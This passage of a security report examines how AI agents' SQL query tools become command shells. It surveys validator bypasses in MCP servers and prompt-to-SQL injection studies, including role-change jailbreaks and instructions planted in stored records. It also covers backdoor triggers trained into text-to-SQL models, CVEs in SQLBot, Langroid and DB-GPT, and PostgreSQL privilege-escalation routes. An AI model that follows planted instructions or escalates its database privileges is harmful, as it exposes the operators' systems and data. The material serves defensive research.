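- The company ran its own PostgreSQL server, and the tool connected to it directly using PostgreSQL's network protocol.
- The tool's role was a superuser or a member of `pg_execute_server_program`.

The last condition is PostgreSQL's own rule for this form of `COPY`. The engine worked as designed, and AWS's validator was the only thing preventing the statement from running. The bulletin doesn't cover databases that AWS manages for customers, presumably because AWS doesn't give customers a true superuser there.

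It is hard to say how many installations met all three conditions. Someone trying out an MCP server on a laptop may well connect as the superuser that PostgreSQL creates during installation, and they have little reason to reconsider if the tool is read-only by default. AWS now recommends a role with minimal privileges as the strongest control, with the validator as a second layer.

HOL dates version 1.1.7, which contains the fix, to June 25, 2026, ten weeks before the first of the two bulletins. Administrators who install every update promptly already had the fix by then, but those who wait for a security notice did not. In the meantime, anyone could have compared the two versions and seen what the old one failed to block.

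AWS's MCP server for MySQL had a similar flaw, which the company disclosed on the same day as the command execution problem. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reports that statements containing comments could get past the read-only check in versions up to 1.0.21, and recommends version 1.0.23. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) explains that the validator searched for patterns of words separated by spaces, so it missed statements that used comments in place of those spaces, which MySQL allows. Statements that read and write server files could therefore reach the engine.

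Those file statements still need MySQL's `FILE` privilege, and AWS advises customers not to grant it to the tool unless they have a specific reason. The bulletin calls the server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says the MySQL user's permissions are the effective boundary. That description is accurate, but most people would infer a much stronger guarantee from the words "read-only".

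### Checking the parsed statement

A more careful validator parses the SQL, as the engine does, and inspects the resulting structure. Programmers call this structure a syntax tree, and each element in it is a node. A simplified tree for the manager's question about sales by region looks like this:

```
SELECT
  column: region
  function: SUM
    column: amount
  from: sales
  group by: region
```

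Parsing the query solves several of the problems with searching its text. The parser removes comments, and quotation marks no longer hide a name. Each statement produces its own tree, so the validator can count the statements. To check functions, the validator searches every branch of each tree and compares each function name with its list.

A validator has to check every branch of a parsed SQL statement, and SQL allows expressions in many places. WeKnora, a framework from the Chinese company Tencent for searching and answering questions about documents, includes a tool that lets a model query a PostgreSQL database. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-30860 Detail* (2026), WeKnora's validator did not look inside array expressions, which list values, or row expressions, which group several values together. A function call can supply any of these values, so an attacker could put a forbidden function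 there and the validator would approve the statement without seeing the function's name.

NVD reports that an attacker without an account could use this flaw to run any code on the database server. PostgreSQL doesn't let ordinary roles load arbitrary native code, so doing this probably required a privileged role. GitLab's *CVE-2026-30860* (2026) nevertheless rates the flaw as critical. Tencent fixed it in version 0.2.12. The NVD and GitLab entries both date from early March 2026.

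Postgres MCP Pro, another MCP server, has a restricted mode that checks function names, but it missed a different part of the parse tree. A `FROM` clause normally names a table, though PostgreSQL also accepts a function that returns rows. PostgreSQL's parser represents such a function as a `RangeFunction` node, and OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) reports that version 0.3.0 did not check names in those nodes. A `SELECT` could therefore read files on the server. A read-only transaction would not have stopped it, because reading a file doesn't change any data.

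The validator has to check function names in a `FROM` clause, as it does everywhere else, so that it can refuse `pg_read_file` without blocking functions that analysts need. For example, analysts use `generate_series` there to produce a list of months, so that a sales report includes months with no sales.

Both failures came from code that accepted parts of a statement without checking them. The developers could have made their validators reject any node type they did not explicitly handle. WeKnora would then have refused queries containing arrays, including legitimate ones, until someone wrote the code to inspect them. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a tool that reads text from strangers, though a developer with paying customers may disagree.

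Even a validator built this way needs maintenance. It has to cover every node type and function in the engine's dialect of SQL. A parser written for PostgreSQL 17 may not handle syntax introduced in version 19, and a parser for standard SQL will incorrectly parse some of what MySQL accepts. SQLite's authorizer avoids much of this work because the engine reports each action that a statement would perform. PostgreSQL and MySQL have no direct equivalent that a query tool can use over its connection, so the tool's developer has to write code that works out those actions from the SQL.

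### How common the failures are

*How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)* (Hildebrand, 2026), a talk at a German security conference, suggests that these cases are not isolated. Hildebrand examined 19 SQL MCP servers that were supposed to be read-only and found vulnerabilities in 18 of them, within 30 minutes each. Hildebrand gives the example of someone using a customer-service chatbot to change product prices or other users' passwords.

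A sample of 19 is small, and counting flaws gives equal weight to one that exposes a setting and one that deletes a database. Some of the vulnerabilities may also matter only when the tool's database role has broad privileges. Still, half an hour is a short search, and a capable AI model could probably do much of it on its own. A developer choosing an MCP server should assume that its read-only mode has an unreported flaw.

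### Checking the role as well as the SQL

The maintainer of LibreDB Studio reached a similar conclusion after the tests on PostgreSQL 18. The usual advice is not to connect as a superuser, but the tool's users enter their own connection details, so the maintainer can't make them choose a role with limited privileges. LibreDB Studio therefore checks the role when it connects and refuses superusers and members of the three predefined roles that give access to server files and programs.

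It also runs only one statement in each transaction and always rolls back. A model could still send a statement that switches the transaction out of read-only mode, but the transaction would end before a second statement could exploit the change.

libredb points out two gaps that remain. The tool checks the role only when it opens a connection. If an administrator later adds the role to `pg_execute_server_program`, connections that are already in the pool stay in use with the new power until the pool discards them. Checking again before each query would shorten that period, at the cost of an extra request to the database every time.

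The other gap is that not all of a role's permissions come from membership. An administrator can directly grant a role permission to call `pg_read_file`. The role then passes all of LibreDB Studio's checks and can still read files in the server's data and log directories. The maintainer is considering querying PostgreSQL to check whether the role may call that function. This would cover `pg_read_file`, but it again requires someone to know in advance which functions to check.

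## How have text-to-SQL systems been made to run commands?

Flaws published in 2026 in two text-to-SQL systems, SQLBot and Langroid, let anyone who could influence the model's input run commands on the database machine. A third system, DB-GPT, let attackers write files. All three ran SQL without checking it, and the database role or engine behind them permitted much more than reading data. Studies from 2023 onwards had already found that people could easily make such systems produce harmful SQL, though those attacks stayed inside the database.

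### Early tests on commercial products

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models*, tested six commercial products that turn questions into SQL. They wrote questions with a fragment of SQL in place of an ordinary value. For the sales manager's assistant, the fragment would replace a region's name. The models often copied the fragment into the SQL they generated, much as a poorly written web application pastes a visitor's input into a query.

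The fragments had three purposes: to reveal details such as the name of the database account, to delete one of MySQL's system databases, and to keep the server busy with a pointless calculation that would take nearly four years. None was meant to run an operating-system command.

ChatGPT and four smaller products only wrote the SQL, so the researchers ran it on their own MySQL server. The sixth product, Baidu-UNIT, a Chinese platform for building chatbots, ran the SQL itself. Baidu had made the database read-only and blocked certain results, and it seemed to remove suspicious symbols from questions. But it didn't clean the text in tables that customers uploaded, so the researchers put their fragments there. They worked out the account name by asking questions that returned rows only when a guess was right. The long calculation left one of Baidu's servers unusable, though others in the cluster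 kept working. Read-only access didn't prevent either attack, because neither changed any data.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the supplier of a text-to-SQL model could hide harmful SQL in it. They added 420 examples to a standard training set of 7,000 questions, so that each of three trigger sentences from a Harry Potter book would make the model write a harmful SQL statement. They trained four open models this way and tested them on 20 databases outside the training data. The triggers worked in all 60 tests on each model. Accuracy on normal questions fell by at most one percentage point, so a company checking only accuracy would probably not notice. A filter that looks for SQL in users' questions wouldn't catch these triggers.

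### LangChain and prompt-to-SQL injection

Many developers build text-to-SQL agents with LangChain, a framework for applications based on language models. It has ready-made components that write a query, run it and answer from the result. According to GitLab's *CVE-2023-32785* (2023), prompt injection in versions before 0.0.247 allowed "execution of arbitrary code against the SQL service", a flaw with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The code is presumably SQL, since GitLab doesn't mention the operating system, but a PostgreSQL superuser can also start programs through SQL.

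Later experiments suggest that the update left the underlying problem in place. In a 2023 preprint, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues attacked a chatbot built with LangChain 0.0.189, which predates the update. The 2025 version of the study, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues' *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, used LangChain 0.1.0, which came after it. The attacks had the same success rates on both versions of LangChain.

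The chatbot belonged to a made-up job marketplace and could read and change every table in a PostgreSQL database. In the preprint's sample code, it connects as `postgres`, which is normally a superuser. The researchers gave it this much access to see whether the model alone could prevent attacks. One version they tested runs a single query per question, and the other, which LangChain calls an agent, can run several. They tried each attack 20 times with GPT-3.5.

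| Attack | How the instruction reached the model | Success, single query | Success, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Typed | 100% | 100% |
| Change a record | Typed | 100% | 100% |
| Read a whole table | Typed | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table although the prompt forbids changes | Typed | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data although the prompt forbids it | Typed | 100% | 100% |
| Make the chatbot give a false answer | Stored in a job advert | 100% | 60% |
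| Change another user's email address, then answer normally | Stored in a job advert | Not possible | 100% |

In the first three attacks, the researchers only had to ask, because LangChain's standard prompt contained no rule against such requests. When they added a rule against changing data, the model refused a direct request to delete a table but complied after they told it to act as an assistant that could run any SQL. They got around the rule protecting other users' data by claiming to be the user whose data they wanted. The same methods could probably have produced a `COPY ... PROGRAM` statement, but the researchers aimed only to read and change data.

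They repeated the attacks on GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to use as agents. Every attack worked at least partly on the other four, though GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the victim's email address but then either revealed the change in the answer or repeated the update endlessly.

The researchers also installed five open-source applications on their own machines: Dataherald, qabot, Na2SQL and two sample agents for Streamlit, a tool for building web applications. They hired two security analysts to attack them, giving each up to three hours per application. Dataherald ran only with GPT-4, while the others ran with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 possible combinations of application, model and attack. A small model the researchers had trained to write malicious prompts succeeded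 in 11, only two of them against GPT-4.

Two of the applications had limits in their code that ruled out some attacks. Dataherald refused queries that change data, so the analysts could only make it give false answers. Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question, so instructions stored in a record couldn't make it run another.

Pedro and colleagues then built LangShield, a set of add-ons for LangChain with four defenses:

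- **Query checking** allows only `SELECT` statements. It stopped the attacks that changed data and took less than a millisecond.
- **Query rewriting** limits a query to the rows that the current user may see. It stopped the attacks that read other people's data and took about two milliseconds.
- **Data preloading** puts the user's own data in the prompt, so the model often doesn't need a query. It also stopped the attacks that read other people's data.
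- **A second model** inspects query results before the first model reads them. It caught stored instructions and took about 0.4 seconds per check.

The second model detected all but about five of 1,120 malicious prompts (99.55%) and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. Many of the malicious prompts were machine-written variations on the analysts' own, so an attacker with a new approach might do better. Query checking that looks only at the type of statement would miss a `SELECT` that writes a file in MySQL or calls a harmful function in PostgreSQL, though none of the seven attacks tried this.

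The preprint had also proposed giving the chatbot a read-only database role. The researchers left this out of LangShield because an administrator has to set it up in the database, outside the framework.

### Typed and stored instructions

Pedro and colleagues call an attack direct when the attacker types the instructions into the chatbot, and indirect when the attacker plants them in data that the model will read later. A direct attacker needs access to the assistant. If only employees can use the sales manager's assistant, most strangers can't attack it directly, and the company can check its records for the account that asked the question.

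An attacker who stores instructions in the data never has to use the assistant. If a customer has left them in a delivery note, the records contain only a harmless question from the manager and a harmful SQL statement from the assistant, so a filter on users' questions does not catch the attack. The same text may work again for other employees until someone deletes it.

The effect also depends on when the model reads the stored text. If the text is in a query's results, the model reads it after the query has run. A system that allows only one query per question can then give a false answer, but it can't run another statement. If the system adds the text to the prompt before the model writes any SQL, the text can influence that one query, so the limit doesn't help.

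### Three flaws in SQLBot

SQLBot, an open-source text-to-SQL system from the DataEase project, was vulnerable to both kinds of attack. NVD's *CVE-2026-33324 Detail*, published in May 2026, describes the direct kind. SQLBot put the user's question straight into the model's prompt and ran the SQL from the model's reply. Anyone with an account could therefore word a question to make the model produce SQL of their choosing. With a PostgreSQL database, that SQL could include `COPY ... FROM PROGRAM` and run a command on the database machine.

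GitHub rated the flaw 9.4, and DataEase fixed it in version 1.7.1. According to NVD, SQLBot had neither filtered the question nor checked the SQL. Checking the SQL is probably more useful than filtering the question, because people can phrase a malicious request in countless ways, whereas software can parse a SQL statement and determine much of what it would do.

NVD doesn't give the database role SQLBot used. Under PostgreSQL's rules, the command could run only if that role was a superuser or a member of `pg_execute_server_program`.

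The stored attack used SQLBot's terminology feature. A company can upload an Excel file that explains its business terms to the model, for example that "net sales" leaves out returned goods. OSV's *CVE-2026-32622* (2026) describes three missing protections in versions up to 1.5.0:

- SQLBot didn't check whether a user had permission to upload terminology, so anyone with an account could do it.
- It stored the descriptions without removing dangerous content.
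- It put them in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, without marking them as reference material.

When a later question brought the planted description into the prompt, the model could follow it and write a `COPY ... TO PROGRAM` statement. The command ran as the `postgres` operating-system account. Limiting SQLBot to one query per question wouldn't have prevented this, because the description reached the model before it wrote any SQL.

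DataEase fixed the terminology flaw in version 1.6.0, but SQLBot continued to run the model's SQL unchecked until 1.7.1. A company that installed only the earlier update could still be attacked through a typed question. The terminology flaw is rated 8.6, lower than the direct one, on the assumption that an attacker couldn't make the database unavailable or harm any other system. That seems too optimistic, since someone who can run commands as the `postgres` account can normally stop the database server.

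OSV's *CVE-2026-32950* (2026) reports that SQLBot versions before 1.7.0 also had an ordinary SQL injection flaw in the code for uploading Excel data. This flaw could lead to command execution without involving the model. DataEase needed three releases to close the three routes. A database role without the right to run programs would have stopped both prompt injection attacks from reaching the shell, and probably this attack too.

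### Langroid's SQL agent

Langroid is a Python framework for building language-model applications, and its `SQLChatAgent` answers questions using a database. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that versions before 0.63.0 ran whatever SQL the model produced. An attacker could influence that SQL through messages to the agent or data returned by a query.

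To reach the operating system, an attack would also need a database privilege such as membership in `pg_execute_server_program` in PostgreSQL, `FILE` in MySQL or access to `xp_cmdshell` in SQL Server.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-382* (2026) includes a demonstration in which a researcher connected a Langroid agent running DeepSeek-V3 to a local PostgreSQL server as `postgres`. A request presented as a test of the software was enough to make the model submit SQL that started a harmless program, which only identified the operating-system account it ran under.

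The researcher typed this request, so the demonstration didn't test instructions hidden in returned data. Such an attack is still plausible, because Pedro and colleagues used text stored in a database to make a LangChain agent send an extra `UPDATE`.

The Langroid flaw has a severity score of 9.8, based on the assumption that an attacker needs no privileges. Like Sonatype's score for `COPY ... PROGRAM`, this score fits a public chatbot with a privileged database role but greatly overstates the danger for an agent whose role has narrow privileges.

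Langroid's developers changed the default so that the component accepts only `SELECT` statements and searches them for dangerous patterns. However, OSV's *GHSA-pmch-g965-grmr* reports that version 0.63.0 still let ordinary `SELECT` statements read server files. Developers who trust everyone and everything that can influence the model can restore the old behavior.

### DB-GPT and the SQL it trusted

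The first DB-GPT flaw let attackers run SQL without going through a model. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-10835* (2025), version 0.6.0's web interface for running SQL from the editor had no access control, so anyone who could reach it could send it any statement. Through DuckDB, an attacker could create files wherever DB-GPT's own account could, without needing any database privilege.

OSV rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 and lists code execution as a possible result. As with MySQL's exports, code execution depends on what other software does with the files.

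DB-GPT's developers responded by filtering the SQL that users sent. In *eosphoros-ai DB-GPT <=0.7.5 Remote command execution* (March 2026), Goku reported that the developers had not filtered the SQL that the model wrote. A user could ask the model for a harmful statement, and DB-GPT would run it because it treated the model's output as trusted. Depending on the database engine, the statement could read files, write files or run commands. VulDB, the vulnerability database that published the report, lists the problem as an incomplete fix.

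Users can influence the SQL a model writes as well as the SQL they type themselves, because the model writes it in response to their words. Programmers can easily miss this, since the model's SQL seems to come from the application itself. A filter placed just before the database engine would have covered both kinds of SQL.

### What the flaws have in common

| Flaw | Way in | Missing protection | Access needed in the database | Severity | Fixed in |
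|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLBot, CVE-2026-33324 | A logged-in user's question | Filtering of the question, checking of the model's SQL | PostgreSQL role that can run programs | 9.4 | 1.7.1 |
| SQLBot, CVE-2026-32622 | Uploaded terminology | Upload permission, cleaning of the text, separation from instructions | PostgreSQL role that can run programs | 8.6 | 1.6.0 |
| Langroid, CVE-2026-25879 | A question or returned data | Checking of the model's SQL | Role that can run programs or use server files | 9.8 | 0.63.0 |
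| DB-GPT, CVE-2024-10835 | SQL sent to the web interface | Access control | None in DuckDB | 9.8 | After 0.6.0 |
| DB-GPT, 2026 report | A question | Checking of the model's SQL | Depends on the engine | Not given | Not given |

The SQLBot scores use a newer version of the rating system than the other two, so small differences between them mean little.

Apart from the original DB-GPT flaw, all of these attacks relied on software that ran a model's SQL without checking it, and on either a privileged role or an unrestricted engine.

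These two conditions probably occur together often. In a later magazine article, *Words Become SQL*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) observe that assistants often have broad database access and that many applications reuse similar prompts and components, so the same configuration mistakes recur. Sample code may contribute to this, since both the 2023 preprint and the Langroid demonstration connect as the superuser `postgres`, which is convenient for an experiment on a researcher's own machine. A developer who copies such code gets a working chatbot whose ordinary answers would not reveal that it has superuser access.

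### Do newer models refuse?

An attack also fails if the model refuses to write the harmful SQL. The models that Pedro and colleagues tested are now old, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that similar techniques no longer worked on the newer models they tried. For example, simply telling the models to ignore earlier instructions did not reliably change their behavior.

The researchers' own experiments tested a different attack, in which an assistant fetches a web address that it should not use. They built a concert-ticket website called TicketOracle, whose assistant could look up events by fetching web addresses. Because the assistant ran on the server, it could also reach administrative pages that outsiders could not. In April 2026, the researchers tried each attack ten times on each of seven models. For four of the attacks, they typed the request into the chat. The numbers are counts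 of successful attempts when the assistant's instructions did not restrict which addresses it could fetch.

| Model | Check whether an internal service is running | Read private user records | Delete or change data | Change data, with an empty reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
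| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers then gave the assistant a list of permitted addresses and told it to refuse all others. This stopped every typed attack on every model. They also hid an instruction in a concert review, which claimed that the list now included an internal address. Without the list, the hidden instruction had succeeded six times with Llama, five times with GPT-oss and never with the other five models. Adding the list reduced its successes to zero with GPT-oss but raised them to ten out of ten with Llama.

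The researchers made the ten attempts at each attack in one conversation, so the attempts were not independent. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter and firmer as the researchers repeated the request, which suggests that its earlier answers affected the later ones. The researchers also didn't adapt their prompts to get past the models that refused, as a determined attacker would. The zeros for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 therefore show only that these models resisted the particular prompts tested.

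How far these results apply to SQL is uncertain. A request for a ticket website's administrative pages is plainly out of place, but a SQL statement that starts a program can serve an ordinary request, such as a compressed export. A model may therefore be less likely to refuse to write one, even when the request comes from an attacker.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

The attacks on text-to-SQL systems described here were all demonstrations by researchers. Peng and colleagues disabled a server in a live service, but they reported the flaws to Baidu, which rated them "Highly Dangerous". Pedro and colleagues attacked applications on their own machines, and the Langroid demonstration used a local database. The published entries for SQLBot, Langroid and DB-GPT do not mention any victims.

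In their magazine article, Pedro and colleagues write that public reports of customers losing databases to these attacks "remain rare", and describe none. They think this is probably because companies disclose little and the systems are fairly new. The scarcity of reports is weak evidence that real attacks haven't happened. A vulnerability entry describes a software fault and often leaves out who was harmed by it. A company investigating a break-in may find only a `COPY` statement from the assistant's usual database role. Unless it has kept the prompts, it may be unable to trace the statement to a question or a customer's note.

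Attackers already know how to use the database features involved, as Remizov's remarks on malware and `COPY ... PROGRAM` show. An agent connected as a superuser could let them in without a database password. Instructions are easy to find, since OSV's Langroid entry contains working code and NVD marks a linked SQLBot advisory as containing an exploit.

None of these studies or vulnerability entries documents an agent using such a feature on its own initiative to finish a task. The researchers weren't looking for this, since the harmful instruction came from an attacker in all their experiments. A fairly simple test would be to give agents a privileged role and ordinary jobs, such as making a compressed copy of the sales table, and record the statements they send.

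## When does a query tool amount to a shell?

A query tool amounts to a shell when someone who controls its SQL can choose which programs a computer runs. The tool's name and code are not enough to tell whether this is possible. Suppose the sales manager's assistant has a tool called `run_query(sql)`, which forwards every string to the database engine. The model sees the same name, description and input wherever a developer installs the tool. Depending on the installation, the assistant might only be able to read a few tables, or it might be able to run any program on the machine that holds the assistant's own keys.

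### One tool in four settings

The managed database in this comparison is Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL, where AWS runs the server. The tool connects with the most powerful account AWS gives a customer.

| The tool's connection | Run commands | Write files | Read files outside the database | Load native code | Where, and with whose rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own PostgreSQL server, as superuser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Database machine, service account |
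| Same server, role that may only `SELECT` | No | No | No | Only code an administrator has installed | Database machine, service account |
| Amazon RDS, customer's administrator | Not on the host, but can call cloud functions if set up | Only to cloud storage, if set up | Only from cloud storage, if set up | Only extensions AWS offers | AWS's machines, with permissions the customer attaches |
| SQLite in the agent's process, `load_extension` enabled | Yes, through a library | SQLite databases, or any file through a library | SQLite databases, or any file through a library | Yes | Agent's machine, agent's account |

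### PostgreSQL as a superuser and with a narrow role

Besides using `COPY` with programs and files, a superuser can load a shared library or write functions in one of PostgreSQL's untrusted languages. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* explains that functions run inside the server process with the service account's permissions. Code with unrestricted memory access can change the server's internal data and bypass any of its access controls, so only superusers may create functions in these languages. The agent still doesn't control the whole machine, because the service account isn't root.

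With the narrow role, the engine rejects `COPY` to or from a file or program, as well as functions such as `pg_read_file`. The engine may still write temporary files while sorting a large result, but the agent can't choose their names or contents.

An ordinary role can call compiled functions that an administrator has installed, and it can load libraries from one plugin directory that the administrator controls. The cell for native code is therefore not a plain "no", but the agent can use only code that somebody else has approved.

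A role granted only `SELECT` can usually do a little more than that, because PostgreSQL gives some permissions to `PUBLIC`, a group that includes every role. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION*, these include permission to call any newly created function, unless someone revokes it. The three "no" cells in this row are therefore correct only if none of those functions does more than the role could do itself.

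### A managed database and an embedded one

AWS's *Understanding the rds_superuser role* says that RDS customers can't access the host's operating system or connect as a true superuser. Their main account is called `postgres`, the usual name for a superuser on a company's own server, but AWS creates it without superuser rights. It belongs to `rds_superuser`, a role that can create databases and other roles, end other users' sessions and add extensions from AWS's list. Supabase's *Roles, superuser access and unsupported operations* describes a similar arrangement and lists `COPY ... FROM PROGRAM` among the operations that customers can't use.

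An agent with the RDS administrator's account can still delete every table the company keeps there. It may also be able to run code elsewhere through AWS Lambda, a service that runs a customer's functions without the customer managing a server. AWS offers an extension that calls these functions from SQL. The customer first has to allow the network connection, attach a cloud identity with permission to call Lambda, and install the extension. A `SELECT` can then start a function, and by default the database waits and returns the function's reply as a row.

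Lambda gives the agent less power than a shell does, because the agent chooses a function's input but not its code. If the only available function converts currencies, the agent can only convert currencies. But AWS has a ready-made policy that lets the database call any of the customer's Lambda functions, and one of them might issue refunds or run a script it receives as input. By default, only `rds_superuser` can make these calls, so an agent with a narrower role can't make them until an administrator grants permission.

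File access works in much the same way. AWS's *Optimized bulk loading in Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL* describes an extension that loads files from S3, AWS's storage service, using an identity that the customer attaches to the database. The extension can also export query results to S3. The agent can reach only the storage that this identity permits, not the host's own files.

SQLite has no statement that runs a command, so the "yes" in its row depends on a suitable library that the assistant's account can read. Without one, the assistant can only open, create and copy SQLite databases. No database administrator controls this setting.

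### Roles that can give themselves more

The table shows what each connection can do immediately. Some roles can also gain more privileges, so an administrator who checks only the current ones may underestimate what the agent can do.

Suppose an IT department gives an assistant's role the `CREATEROLE` property so that it can create database accounts for new employees. Haas explains in *Surviving Without a Superuser* that before PostgreSQL 16, a role with this property could add any role to any predefined role, including `pg_execute_server_program`. The assistant could therefore gain the right to run programs, use it to take over the service account, and then become a superuser. Haas, a PostgreSQL developer who worked on the change in version 16, called the property "basically useless" wherever security mattered.

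In version 16, a role with `CREATEROLE` can grant membership only in roles for which it has the separate `ADMIN OPTION` permission. pganalyze's *Postgres 16* notes that cloud providers had already changed the old behavior. The PostgreSQL project still supports version 15, however, so a company's own server may be fully patched and still follow the old rule.

One agent can also change what another can do. The administrator's account on RDS can grant `rds_superuser` to other roles. If a company connects one assistant with that account and a second with a role that can only read sales data, anyone who controls the first assistant's SQL can grant `rds_superuser` to the second assistant's role. A review of that role done before the grant would not show the new privileges.

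Settings that contain shell commands are another route. PostgreSQL's `archive_command`, for example, holds the command the server runs to copy completed parts of its change log to a backup. Haas mentioned it in a mailing-list discussion as one way a superuser can reach the operating system. Since version 15, a superuser can let another role change a single setting, so an agent that isn't a superuser could be able to change `archive_command` if someone granted it that permission for a maintenance job.

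PostgreSQL's `allow_alter_system` switch can disable the usual SQL command for changing the server's configuration. PostgreSQL's *Version and Platform Compatibility* warns that the switch "must not be regarded as a security feature", since a superuser can make the same change in many other ways. It is for companies that manage settings with an outside tool and want to prevent well-meaning administrators from bypassing that tool. LWN, a news site covering free software, reports that Haas worried during the debate over the switch that people would mistake it for protection and file vulnerability reports when superusers got around it. Someone assessing an agent could also mistake the switch for protection.

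### Functions that run with someone else's rights

A PostgreSQL function normally runs with the privileges of its caller, but one marked `SECURITY DEFINER` runs with the privileges of its owner. This is useful when a role needs carefully limited use of privileges it doesn't have.

Imagine that a superuser at the manager's company once wrote such a function, `import_prices`, to load a supplier's price file from the server's disk. By default every role can call it, including the assistant's. How much this adds to the assistant's reach depends on the code:

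- If the function always loads the same file, the assistant can only repeat the import.
- If the function takes a file name as an argument, the assistant may be able to load any file that the service account can read.
- If the function passes the argument to a shell, the assistant may be able to run commands.

A list of the assistant's own privileges and memberships would look the same in all three cases, so an administrator has to read the functions as well.

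Even a function that takes no dangerous argument can be exploited. PostgreSQL's manual gives the example of a function that checks a password against a table. If the function doesn't fix the order in which the engine searches for tables, a caller can create a temporary table with the same name, and the function will read that one instead. The manual recommends setting the search order in the function's definition, with temporary tables last.

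Code written by a weaker user can also gain rights when a more powerful user runs it. *Function Security* warns that functions and triggers let users "Trojan horse others with relative ease". A trigger is code that runs automatically when a table changes, usually with the privileges of the person making the change. If an agent can create one on the sales table, it can leave code there that gains an administrator's rights when an administrator next updates the table. A role that may only `SELECT` can't do this, but a developer who lets an agent build its own tables for analysis may also be letting it create functions, which an administrator could later call without suspicion.

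### Two tools that add up to a shell

A query tool that can write files but not run commands can still amount to a shell if another tool runs those files. Suppose the assistant's query tool uses DuckDB and can save results in a reports folder, while a second tool runs the report scripts in that folder. Together they let the model write a script and then run it, though a developer could reasonably consider each tool harmless, since one writes files and the other runs only the company's own scripts.

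Researchers found a real combination of this kind in another of Anthropic's reference implementations, an MCP server for Git. Git tracks changes to files, and its settings can name programs for it to run. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports that the server let a model set up a Git repository in any directory. A prompt injection could use this to run code, but only if the same agent also had a tool for writing files. The Git server could delete files on its own.

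According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*, Anthropic accepted the reports in September 2025 and released fixes that December. Cyata advised users to update and to review how they combine MCP servers, especially Git and file access. The same advice applies to a query tool that can write files, because an administrator can't learn from its documentation what other tools the agent has.

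### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, calls the general problem "excessive agency". Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong. The entry covers an agent that runs a shell command by mistake as well as one under attack. Excessive agency was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it is third in the 2026 edition.

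OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes, which help to separate what is constant across the four settings from what varies:

- Excessive functionality means that a tool can do things the task doesn't need. `run_query` has this fault in every setting, because the manager wants sales figures and the tool accepts any SQL.
- Excessive permissions means that the tool's identity in another system can do too much. OWASP's example is a tool for reading data whose database identity can also insert, update and delete. A superuser connection goes much further than that, while a role that can read only the sales table doesn't have the fault at all.
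- Excessive autonomy means that the agent takes high-impact actions without independent approval. This depends on the application around the tool, so two companies with identical databases can differ.

SQLite fits this scheme less neatly because it has no roles. The excess is partly in the engine's functionality, which the developer extended by enabling `load_extension`, and partly in the permissions of the agent's operating-system account.

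OWASP also advises developers to avoid open-ended tools where they can, such as those that run a shell command or fetch a web address. If an application needs to write a file, it should have a tool that only writes files. The entry doesn't say whether a tool that accepts any SQL is open-ended in the same sense, and there are two reasonable ways to answer.

### Two readings of the same tool

One answer, the shell reading, is to treat an agent that can send arbitrary SQL as if it had a shell until someone shows that its privileges are narrow. A company that adopts this reading would put the manager's assistant in the same category as a coding agent, with the same isolation and monitoring, and move it to a lower category if a check showed that its database role had narrow privileges. DuckDB's developers take nearly this position on their own engine when they tell users to treat its SQL like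 Bash code.

The main argument for treating a query tool as a shell is that nobody can tell from the tool alone what an agent can do. An administrator also has to know the database role's memberships, the functions it can call and who owns them, the settings it can change, and the agent's other tools. Several of these can change without any change to the agent. The developer of a published MCP server can determine even less, because each customer chooses the role.

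The other answer, the role reading, is that a query tool has limits and the fault lies in giving the role too many privileges. The PostgreSQL project took this view of `COPY ... PROGRAM` in 2019, pointing out that the feature added a command within an existing security boundary. By the same reasoning, a query tool adds only access to the role.

The role reading has the advantage of identifying what needs fixing. If people regard every query tool as a shell, an administrator may see little point in replacing a superuser connection with a more limited one, although that change removes most of the danger. But the role reading relies on someone checking the role, and researchers' sample code that connects as `postgres` suggests that people often don't. It also has to count SQLite's switches and the agent's operating-system account as a kind of role, or it doesn't cover embedded engines.

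### Where the verdicts differ

Once the facts are known, both readings give the same answer for two of the four settings. An agent connected as a superuser counts as able to run commands, and an agent with a thoroughly checked `SELECT` role does not.

The shell reading and the role reading differ most when nobody has examined the agent's role. Under the shell reading, the company should assume that the agent can run programs, and decide on that basis what text it may read and which machine it may use. Under the role reading, the company has a query tool whose configuration is still unknown. The shell reading seems better here because its possible mistake is much less harmful. Treating a harmless agent as dangerous for a few days causes some inconvenience, whereas the opposite mistake could let text in a customer's delivery note trigger commands on the database machine.

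The managed database is a milder case. Under the role reading, the agent has no shell because customers can't reach the host. The shell reading also requires checking which Lambda functions the agent can call. If it can call none, it has no shell under either reading, although neither reading makes the RDS administrator's account a sensible choice for it.

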